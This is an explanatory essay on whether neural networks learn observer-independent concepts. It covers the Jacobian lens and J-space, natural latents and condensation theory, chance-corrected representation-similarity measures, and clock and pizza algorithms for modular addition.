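In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a set of units that many parts of a model can use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* draws on global workspace theory, a theory of the brain. In this theory, most mental processing is unconscious, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace from which many processes can read. The researchers looked for something with the same function in language models and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

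Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the words a model produces, now or later. For each layer ℓ they computed the matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

whose entries give the change in each final activation per unit change in each activation at layer ℓ. They averaged over positions in the text and over a thousand prompts, so that the matrix would reflect a general tendency and not the needs of one prompt. Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary.

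The method assigns each token a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of sums of a few of these directions with positive coefficients. Each direction is labeled by its token from the model's own output vocabulary, so researchers don't have to write labels the way they do for SAE features.

The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so they should be expected to affect a model's output. A stronger test is whether they also carry steps of reasoning that don't appear in the output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected answer in 70 per cent of trials on a set of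 50 prompts.

Other directions might have worked just as well, so the researchers also built probes for the unspoken step without using the lens, then split each probe into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers blocked its later effect on the relevant J-space directions. The share of variance a component explains, which matters for an SAE's reconstructions, is therefore a poor guide to how much the model uses it.

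They also checked whether different computations could use the same direction. If they can, exchanging France for China should change the country's capital, language and continent together, and in their example it did. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange gave the expected answer 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

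In another experiment, information was present throughout but used only for some tasks. The model read passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whichever task it was given. When researchers swapped the Spanish direction for the French one, the model changed its answer about which language the passage was in. Asked to name an author who wrote in that language, it switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have relied on some other record of the language for that task. Someone who had looked only at the lens could easily have concluded that the Spanish direction was responsible for the Spanish text.

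The J-space also leaves out most of what happens in the model. It never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still did well at tasks such as classifying sentiment, but its accuracy on questions that need an unspoken step fell close to zero. The researchers can't yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

The method also has limits. The basic lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its output. There are also more token directions than dimensions, so an activation vector has no unique decomposition into them without further criteria, and the researchers call their limit on the number of active directions "somewhat arbitrary". The main experiments were on Anthropic's own models.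 Anthropic invited outside comments, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists behind the workspace theory. However, their questions had already influenced the report while Anthropic was writing it.

### Use at what level?

A critic could object that appealing to "use" only raises the same problem again. To say that later layers use the concept "blue square", we have to describe what those layers do, and we can describe them at more than one level too.

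Suppose c is the strength of blue in the activations, q is the strength of square, and a later unit computes

ReLU(c + q − 1)

If both strengths are always 0 or 1, the unit is active only for blue squares. We could say that it uses one feature, "blue square", or that it uses two features and requires both. Both descriptions fit the outputs equally well. But if the strengths can take other values, c = 2 and q = 0 gives an output of 1, the same as for a blue square, even though no square is present, because the unit responds to the sum of the strengths. The first two descriptions are accurate only over a limited range of inputs, and that range doesn't depend on who is describing the unit.

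The objection is stronger for a whole network. Thousands of neurons read from the same residual stream, so almost every direction will affect something later on, and the criterion "used by later layers" excludes very little. The criterion is more selective if it specifies what the direction is used for. The Spanish direction, for example, is used for naming the language but apparently not for continuing the text. We choose which uses to test, but the results don't depend on who runs the experiment.

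Harding uses probes as stand-ins for later layers, because we know exactly how those layers process activations but not how they extract information about a property such as part of speech. She counts information as removed only if every plausible probe can extract less of it. She suggests that a plausible probe should be linear and that no smaller probe of the same kind should do as well. She treats both criteria as provisional and says that deciding which probes are plausible is an open problem. The criteria don't bring in an outside observer if evidence about the later layers supports them, but if researchers prefer small linear probes only because they are easier to work with, part of the result depends on that preference.

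Gurnee and colleagues also made choices, such as measuring effects on words and averaging over a thousand prompts, but their main results held when they changed the number of prompts or counted only effects on the next word. They then used the model's weights to check the units, measuring how strongly each MLP responds to different directions. In the middle layers, the response to the lens's directions rose to about ten times the response to random ones. But in the earliest of those layers, the MLPs responded even more strongly to some SAE features that were closely aligned with the J-space. The researchers took this as a sign that their lens only partly captures the directions the model uses.

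## Abstractions fixed by the structure of the world

Two networks with different weights may read their activations differently, so a unit that one network uses may mean nothing to the other. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason to expect agreement anyway. Networks and people learn about the same world, and the world may favour some summaries over others. His natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims:

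1. Distant parts of the world affect one another through relatively little information, so a short summary of one part is enough to predict what happens far away.
2. Many kinds of mind, including AI systems, will learn to use these summaries.
3. Everyday human concepts are among them.

The first claim could be true without the second, and both could be true without the third. People often merge the first two. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay by a critic of the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that some summaries are natural in the sense that a wide variety of minds should converge on them. This description does not explain why they would converge.

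A mouse running from a cat illustrates the first claim. It needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair moves, because noise drowns out the effects of the hairs before they reach the mouse. Wentworth also has a mathematical argument, the telephone theorem. Suppose X₀ affects X₁, which affects X₂, and so on, like a message passing along a line of children. If I(X₀; Xₜ) is the information that the first and a later variable share, then

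I(X₀; X₁) ≥ I(X₀; X₂) ≥ I(X₀; X₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

A quantity that can't rise or go below zero must level off, so whatever survives over a long distance passes from step to step almost without loss. But Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected in a detailed 2023 critique of Wentworth's work that the theorem doesn't show that what survives is small, since a perfect wire would satisfy it while transmitting everything.

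The main argument for the second claim comes from language. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so learning an arbitrary way of sorting images into dogs and non-dogs would take about 2 to the power of 8 million labelled examples. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal explanation of the theory, points out that people usually need between one and five. They must therefore have already noticed most of the pattern, even though different people saw different dogs. This is good evidence that humans share a small set of candidate concepts, but weaker evidence about minds in general, because humans also have similar brains. Measured similarities between neural networks are more relevant, although the networks might be similar only because they learned from the same data.

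### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, say exactly what kind of summary different minds would have to share. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world and Λ a latent. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that the parts are independent given Λ:

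P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

The second, redundancy, is that we can work out Λ from either part alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Suppose an artist draws random green and purple lines, then copies only the green ones onto a second sheet, where a friend adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent between the two pictures because we can see all of them in either picture, and once we know them, we can learn nothing more about one picture from the other.

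Few real cases are this clean, so the definition also has an approximate form:

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε_med

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε_red

The first line limits the information the parts still share once we know Λ. The second limits the uncertainty that remains about Λ after we see one part. Both errors are in bits.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who may use quite different latents. It has three premises:

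- They give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- They divide their observations into the same two parts.
- Each agent's latent satisfies mediation.

Under these premises, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" half follows from the independence of X₁ and X₂ given any value of Bob's latent. Given that value, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent. They are always equal because both are Alice's latent, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Alice's latent therefore has just one value for each value of Bob's.

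For the other half, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of each variable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

In the approximate case, Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's, where ε_med is the mediation error of Bob's latent and ε_red is the redundancy error of Alice's. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they contain the same information.

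The theorem guarantees agreement between agents who meet its premises, if a natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell say that one doesn't always exist, and the theorem doesn't show that most concepts are natural latents.

### A coin flipped in two batches

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias p, its probability of landing heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it 10,000 times and then another 10,000 times. The fraction of heads in a batch typically differs from p by about

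√(p(1 − p) / 10,000)

which is at most 0.005. Either batch alone therefore gives the bias to within about 0.005. Given the bias, the batches are independent. So the bias satisfies mediation exactly and redundancy approximately.

With batches of three flips, redundancy fails, because three flips are too few to distinguish a bias of 0.5 from one of 0.6. No other variable works either. A perfectly redundant variable would always have to take the same value for both batches, but any two results can occur together, even three heads in one batch and three tails in the other, so the variable would have to be a constant. A constant doesn't make the batches independent, because if the first batch is all heads, the probability that the second is too rises from 25 to 57 per cent.

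The same reasoning rules out an exact natural latent for the large batches, so the quality of the approximation matters. The bias has infinitely many decimal places, which no batch can fully determine, and we have to round it to measure redundancy in bits.

| Bias rounded to | Uncertainty left after one batch | Information the batches still share |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest 0.1 | About 0.1 bits | About 2.2 bits |
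| The nearest 0.01 | About 1 bit | About 0.2 bits |

The batches share about 5.5 bits of information in total. Rounding the bias to the nearest 0.1 loses too much of it, because a count of 6,200 heads in the first batch predicts the second batch better than "about 0.6" does. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 keeps a second digit, which one batch often isn't enough to determine. Adding more flips doesn't remove this conflict, because larger batches also share information about finer digits. The bias is therefore only approximately a natural latent.

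Wentworth and Lorell avoid the problem in their own worked example by asking a coarser question, whether a batch of 1,000 flips has more heads or more tails. Knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer for the first, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. Their theorem then implies that the bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

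### The temperature of a gas

Wentworth's favourite physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Its temperature can be estimated from even a small region. A cube of air 0.03 millimetres across holds roughly 10¹² molecules, whose energies determine the temperature to about one part in a million. Collisions scramble everything else, so once the temperature is known, the exact state of one small region is almost no help in predicting the state of another far away. As with the coin, the parts must be large enough, since ten molecules would give the temperature only to within about 26 per cent.

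The latents depend on what is being compared. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* considers a gas in a piston that can expand, leak and exchange heat. Regions of the gas share temperature, pressure and density, any two of which determine the third. Two such pistons share only their pressure if they push against each other, and only their temperature if they exchange heat but don't push. When the gas freezes into a rigid block, the block's position and orientation become natural latents, because both can be determined from any piece of it.

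### Who chooses the parts?

Someone has to choose which variables describe a system, how to divide it into parts, and over what distance or time to compare them. Physicists call these choices coarse-graining, and one could object that they make the resulting abstractions observer-relative.

Chan, Lang and Jenner showed how much the choice of variables can matter. Suppose two particles on a line are both near 1 or both near −1, with small independent random shifts. If the parts are the two positions, x₁ and x₂, the side they are on is a natural latent, because either position reveals it. But we can also describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them:

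m = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and d = x₂ − x₁

Positions of 1.1 and 0.9 have mean m = 1 and difference d = −0.2. Positions of −0.9 and −1.1 have m = −1 and the same d, so only m depends on the side. If the shifts follow the same bell curve, m and d are independent, and the only natural latent left is a constant. Physicists use both the original positions and the pair m and d to describe such systems.

A gas's energy mediates only between times that are far enough apart, because the exact positions of its molecules still predict their positions a moment later. Too great a distance can also make a property irrelevant, since a gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it but makes no detectable difference in another galaxy.

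Wentworth replies that physics supplies a preferred division. Influences spread from each place to its neighbours, so variables that mix distant places are contrived. The way we describe each place on its own doesn't matter, because both conditions depend only on information, so any one-to-one recoding of X₁ alone leaves them unchanged. The exact boundaries usually don't matter either, since many choices of well-separated regions in a gas give the same temperature.

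This is a good reply for gases, but Jenner doubts that locality settles every case, because the centre of mass combines distant places and is still a reasonable variable. It explains the flight of a thrown hammer, for example. However, explaining what two places have in common is a different task from explaining how a whole body moves. The choice of parts is therefore largely a choice of which question to ask, and that doesn't by itself make the answer observer-relative.

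A transformer is already divided into some parts, such as layers and token positions. The coordinates of its residual stream are less suitable as parts, because we can rotate them without changing the model's outputs. Such a rotation could create or remove natural latents, as the change from x₁ and x₂ to m and d did.

The premise that both agents assign the same probabilities is harder to defend as independent of the observer. A reasoner who knew the state of every molecule would give that state a probability of 1. Observing one region would then tell the reasoner nothing new about another, and the natural latent would be a constant. The theorem therefore doesn't show that this reasoner needs temperature. It does imply that the reasoner would find temperature when working out what agents with a given uncertainty must share. Natural latents are objective relative to a probability distribution,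 which may differ between agents who know different things.

### Dogs, laws and the number three

Each human concept has to be checked separately to see whether it is a natural latent. For the concept of a dog, *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses large random groups of dogs as the parts, because a single dog may have three legs and so not show what dogs are generally like. Either group is enough to work out the general properties of dogs, and given those properties, the groups are roughly independent.

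This seems circular, because we need the concept of a dog to assemble the groups. The essay answers that clustering algorithms are circular in the same way and still work. They guess which items belong together, estimate the properties of each group, reassign the items and repeat until nothing changes. This process usually has only a few stable results. A reader objected that someone still has to decide to measure fur and genomes rather than other things. Wentworth's side replies that almost any broad selection of measurements would separate dogs from everything else. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about data that the theorem doesn't establish.

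Social facts can qualify too. People could change their laws, but only by changing how police, courts and citizens behave. An alien who wanted to predict their behavior would have to take the laws into account, just as it would have to take money into account to predict what happens in a Paris café.

Numbers fit this definition less well. A cup, a shoe and a lamp on a table are three objects, but examining any one of them doesn't show that there are three. If the number three is a natural abstraction, we would have to choose different parts to show it under this definition.

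### From shared information to features

Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem doesn't establish how a mind stores it. Chan, Lang and Jenner's most important criticism for neural networks is that information theory doesn't account for how hard information is to extract. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them may take impractically long. Similarly, Alice's latent could be a function of Bob's that nobody can compute in practice. Wentworth accepted this criticism, which resembles the problem with unrestricted alignment maps, where a complicated enough function could match almost any algorithm to a network.

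Suppose a language model predicts the second half of an article perfectly from its activations on the first half. The activations then satisfy mediation, so by the theorem they must determine any natural latent between the halves. But the information about that latent could be spread over many layers, with no single direction that tracks it. The theorem therefore supports claims about what information the model has more than claims about how the model represents it.

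A natural latent combines everything the parts of a system share, without dividing it into separate features. The two halves of an article about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, share a topic, a language, a style and perhaps the author's opinions. The natural latent includes all of these, and any one-to-one recoding of it counts as the same latent. Researchers looking for features want to separate the topic from the language, but the conditions that define a natural latent provide no basis for doing so.

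### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, tries to divide a bundle of information into separate pieces. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) contrasts it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which is about encoding information when we have to encode all of it. Condensation favours arrangements that let us answer a question by retrieving only the relevant pieces. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski compares this to water vapour condensing into separate droplets, whereas compression mashes everything together.

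The artist's pictures show the difference. Suppose the shared green lines contain one bit and each person's purple lines contain another, so each picture contains two bits and the pair contains three. For each set of pictures, we add up the information in every piece that contributes to any picture in the set, then compare the total with the minimum information needed to describe the set.

| How a model stores the three bits | Bits for the first picture | Bits for the second picture | Bits for both |
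|---|---|---|---|
| As a single block | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The first picture, then what is new in the second | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Green lines and each set of purple lines separately | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Least possible | 2 | 2 | 3 |

All three arrangements are equally short for the pair, so overall compression doesn't distinguish between them. Only the third is as short as possible for every set, which makes it a perfect condensation.

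*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives a larger example with 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones does badly on most sets of points. A model with separate variables for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the clusters' common shape does much better.

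Eisenstat proved that perfect condensations of the same observations agree. For any set of observations, the pieces in one model that contribute to every member of the set jointly determine the corresponding pieces in the other model, and vice versa. Gillen and Chiang show that agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. But a perfect condensation requires that any one observation reveal every piece that contributes to it, so one may again not exist. Eisenstat also proved a theorem for imperfect condensations, in which the agreement weakens as the errors grow.

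Both theories are still far from covering ordinary concepts, and few people work on them. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates the effort at the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. Wentworth hoped to prove that natural abstractions lead to a simple family of probability distributions, but by 2023 his proof had failed and he thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the claim was false. Chan, Lang and Jenner criticised the lack of major experiments, given that Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mostly empirical.

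Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, looks for conditions loose enough to hold in interesting cases but strict enough to guarantee agreement. In his best-developed example, which is artificial, each observation is a sum of rolls of several biased dice, and the biases are the pieces to recover. He sees reason to think that many natural cases, such as the colours at different points in a visual scene, won't meet his current conditions. A tree and its branches, for example, differ too little in scale to separate cleanly.

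Eisenstat also considers a random walk, in which a number goes up or down by chance at each step. One model might summarise the walk by its values at certain moments, and another by its values at different moments. He expects each value in one model to be roughly predictable from a few values in the other, but not to match any single one. Two minds could then know nearly the same things about the walk without sharing any concepts.

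## Whether different networks learn the same concepts

The theory of natural latents gives a reason to expect different minds to share some concepts, but only experiments can show whether real networks do. Researchers can train several networks separately and compare what they learned. If the networks match, this supports an argument against observer-relativity:

1. Independently trained networks arrive at the same units.
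2. The best explanation is structure in the data, or in the world that the data come from.
3. Therefore the units are not products of the observer.

The first premise is false if networks solve the same task in different ways, or if they seem to match only because the measure of similarity is faulty. The second is false if the networks match for some other reason, such as having similar architectures. Even if both are true, the structure in the data may come partly from people, who took the photographs and wrote the texts that most networks learn from.

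If the argument fails, the units could still be privileged. A petrol engine has pistons and an electric motor doesn't, but pistons still explain how the petrol engine works.

### From curve detectors to a shared model of reality

Olah and colleagues proposed universality in 2020 based on a few simple features, such as curve detectors, found in several image classifiers. They treated this evidence as anecdotal. We should also expect networks to share simple visual features more than others, because edges and curves efficiently describe almost any photograph. Networks that all have curve detectors might not share features for dogs or bridges.

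In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and a sentence about it both depend on the bridge, so a good enough model of images or text should represent the bridge itself.

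An image model and a language model have activation vectors of different lengths and no axes in common. Researchers therefore compare how each network relates its inputs to one another. They give n photographs to the image model and the matching captions to the language model. One measure, mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN), lists the k photographs closest to each photograph and the k captions closest to its caption, and reports the average overlap between the two lists. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes account of the similarities between all pairs of inputs. If X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted, the linear version is

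CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if one network's activations are a rotated or rescaled copy of the other's.

### Correcting similarity scores for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that these scores can be high even when two networks have nothing in common. One cause is width. If both networks' activations are independent random numbers, linear CKA is about d/(n + d), where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 pairs of images and captions, that is 0.2 for a width of 256 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each input resembles only itself in both networks, and CKA counts this as agreement. The effect is smaller for real activations because they are concentrated in fewer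 directions. For mKNN with k = 10, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent, at any width.

Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two networks with 24 and 32 layers, the reported score is the highest of 768.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they took the score τ that only 5 per cent of them exceeded, and defined the corrected score as

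(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

where s is the original score. An original score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following Huh and colleagues' procedure. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. In pairs with more capable language models, the two models' representations matched more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

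The researchers say the convergence in CKA has largely disappeared, although a correlation of 0.45 is still some trend. The mKNN result is more robust, but the correlation shows only that agreement is higher among more capable models, not how high it is.

Neither measure shows that networks share features. Rotating all of a network's activations changes neither score, so two networks could match perfectly on neighbours and still use different directions. Researchers can look for shared features more directly by training an SAE on each of two language models and pairing entries that are active on the same texts. But SAEs trained on the same model also differ in many entries, so a mismatch between two models is informative only if it is larger than the mismatch between two SAEs trained on the same model.

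### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers often compare mechanisms using modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Experiments often use 59 "hours" instead of 12.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that a small transformer solved this task by placing the numbers on circles. If there are p numbers, the position of a is

(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p

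where the whole number k sets the spacing. The network then seemed to add the angles. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1. Getting the new position from the old ones requires products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), which attention can provide. The network's score for each possible answer c is

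cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is correct.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this the clock algorithm and described a different one in a transformer with constant attention. The pizza algorithm averages the two positions, which gives the point

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The average of 10 and 3 is 0.26 from the centre, in the direction of 15 degrees, and the average of 11 and 2 is 0.71 from the centre in the same direction. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. The MLP can approximate this doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by trying all possible inputs, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this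 does not show how the MLP does the doubling.

The pizza algorithm's score for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness because when it is 0, every answer gets the same score. This happens with 1 and 7, which are opposite each other on the clock, so their average is the centre. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

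When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the output scores and the clock formula explained 75 per cent. The network got only 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three. A standard transformer, which seemed to use the clock algorithm, got every sum right with three. When the researchers gradually replaced constant attention with learned attention, networks switched quite sharply from one algorithm to the other. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves.

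Taken at face value, this contradicts the first premise. The networks learned the same task perfectly, but changing their design was enough to change the algorithm.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Thirteen numbers meet the first condition and seven meet the second, but the only number that meets both is 10.

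This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime, but a network can do something similar with waves. The wave cos(2π × 6x/59) is within about 5 per cent of its peak when x is 0, 10, 20, 29, 30, 39 or 49, so it roughly picks out multiples of 10. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. A wave with 7 in place of 6 picks out a different set, and only 0 is in both sets. Adding the two waves gives 2 for 0 and at most 1.77 for any other number. Using more frequencies usually widens the gap between the right answer and the rest.

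They also proved how many frequencies are enough. If a network uses m random frequencies, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, as long as

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for p = 59, and nine for p = 5,900. In trained clock networks, pizza networks and MLPs, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of p. Replacing the neurons' activity with fitted waves also kept accuracy perfect under a wide range of training settings.

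The abstract algorithm doesn't specify how a network combines a and b, which is where the clock and pizza algorithms differ. It fits many possible networks, but it still correctly predicts how the number of frequencies grows.

In a follow-up, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, claim that the supposed clock networks don't use the clock algorithm. They studied all the neurons with the same frequency together. In the first layer, the input to such a neuron is approximately

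cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If φ = ψ for each neuron, the group's values for all pairs of numbers lie on a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If φ and ψ vary independently, the values lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither shape is the circle expected from the clock algorithm. The researchers found a disc in both the clock network and the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, with two dimensions accounting for over 99 per cent of the variance in each. They found a torus only in MLPs that received the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of added together.

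Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of transformer use the same algorithm, but their statistics are less clear-cut. The networks are more alike than the names "clock" and "pizza" suggest, but they differed significantly on every measure. The differences in where their neurons were most active were small, but the researchers describe the difference in gradient symmetricity as "very strong". This measures how similarly the output responds to small changes in the two numbers' vectors, and Zhong and colleagues had introduced it to tell clocks from pizzas. Some neurons in the supposed clock networks also contained a wave that depended on a + b, as would be expected if they used the clock algorithm.

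| What we compare | Clock and pizza networks |
|---|---|
| Answers | The same |
| Use of several waves to single out the sum | The same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Shape of the first layer's values | Nearly the same, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Formula for the output scores | Different, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| Choice of frequencies | Varies from one network to another |

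### The same at what level?

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* makes this dependence on level exact with a criterion called interpretive equivalence. An interpretation is an algorithm stated in terms of a fixed set of variables. Its implementations are all the circuits of which it is a causal abstraction, given a permitted class of alignment maps. Two interpretations A₁ and A₂ are approximately equivalent if

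d_H(I(A₁), I(A₂)) < ε

where I(A) is the set of A's implementations. The Hausdorff distance d_H is the farthest that any member of one set is from the nearest member of the other, so a small distance means that every implementation of one algorithm is close to an implementation of the other.

Whether two networks count as equivalent depends on which variables the interpretation includes. If its only variable is the final answer, every network that does the task implements it, so all successful networks are equivalent. If it includes every activation, only an exact copy is equivalent. The researchers found that a definition of equivalence that didn't fix the level of abstraction gave pathological results.

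An interpretation of clock and pizza networks might specify only which approximate cosets contain the sum, and both kinds of network could then implement it. If it also includes a variable for the score that each circle gives the right answer, the two formulas conflict. For 1 and 7 on the 12-hour clock, the clock formula gives a score of 1 and the pizza formula gives 0.

The level we need often depends on the question. We can ignore the difference between a and b when predicting how many frequencies a network will use for a larger p, but we need it to predict which sums a pizza network will get wrong after losing a circle.

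The researchers also devised a test that doesn't require knowing either network's algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering parts outside the circuit for the task, then check whether a network's activations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the other network. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. Each round has two such checks, one for each network. If s is the number of checks in which the network's own variant is at least as close, then after N rounds the score is

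1 − |s/N − 1|

The score is 0 if a network's own variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, in which case the test can't distinguish the two networks' implementations.

They tried the test on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted. The sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average against each other, but 0.01 against the counting algorithms, so the test also detected partial similarity.

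They then tested language models on sentences like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi. Previous studies had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in the Pythia models. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. These scores agree with the earlier findings, but the test isn't fully independent of them because it used their circuits to choose which parts to alter. The results suggest that language models can complete the same sentences using different mechanisms, and that a mechanism can persist as models in one family get larger.

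### Shared data, shared designs and shared methods

One objection to the second premise is that networks agree because they learn from data that people selected. This can't explain why networks agree about modular addition, where the data are just a table of sums, but similar designs or training methods could.

Almost all studies of these circuits used learning rules based on backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that varying the learning rule produced the same wave-based computation but changed how widely it was spread, from a few neurons to nearly all of them. Applying the same intervention after training redistributed a circuit's outgoing weights without changing its accuracy. This suggests that the task favours the wave-based algorithm, while the learning rule affects how the network spreads it over neurons.

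The algorithm may also reappear in other tasks. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a model trained on a more complicated arithmetic task, in which a neuron's activity almost perfectly matches the theoretical formula for modular addition. But in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks with the same task and loss function learned different mechanisms. Depending on their starting values, they switched rhythms either through changes in amplitude or through interference between phases.

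The objection about human data is more serious for images and text. Of the five families of vision models that Gröger and colleagues compared with language models, two learned from images with captions and one from images with human labels, so their agreement with language models might come from the words. The other two families learned from unlabelled images, and video models showed the same trend with and without training on labelled clips, so labels don't seem to be the whole explanation. But people still chose what to photograph and film. Adding satellite images or medical scans would make the data more varied, but people also designed the satellites and scanners and decided where to point them.

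If this objection is right, agreement between networks is weak evidence that their concepts reflect a world independent of people. But it doesn't follow that the concepts are products of the researcher studying the network, because the people who took the photographs are part of the network's history, much as the people who use money are part of the café that the Martian studies.

Using the same comparison method on every network can also make them look alike. Uncorrected CKA, for example, can make even random numbers look similar.

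### Experiments that could separate the causes

To find out which cause is responsible, researchers can vary one at a time.

| Possible cause of agreement | Experiment | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| What people choose to photograph or write about | Train networks on physical measurements or simulations | Networks given different kinds of data about the same things still agree |
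| Similar architectures or learning rules | Vary the architecture and learning rule but keep the data the same | The agreement remains |
| The comparison method | Repeat the comparison on untrained networks | The agreement disappears |

The first experiment could use models of molecules and materials, with one trained on chemical formulas written as strings of symbols and another on the positions of atoms in space. If both represented the same molecules as similar, even after correction for chance, photographs and captions couldn't explain the agreement. Chemists would still have chosen the notation and the molecules, so a stricter version would draw the molecules at random and compare models trained only on simulated physical properties.

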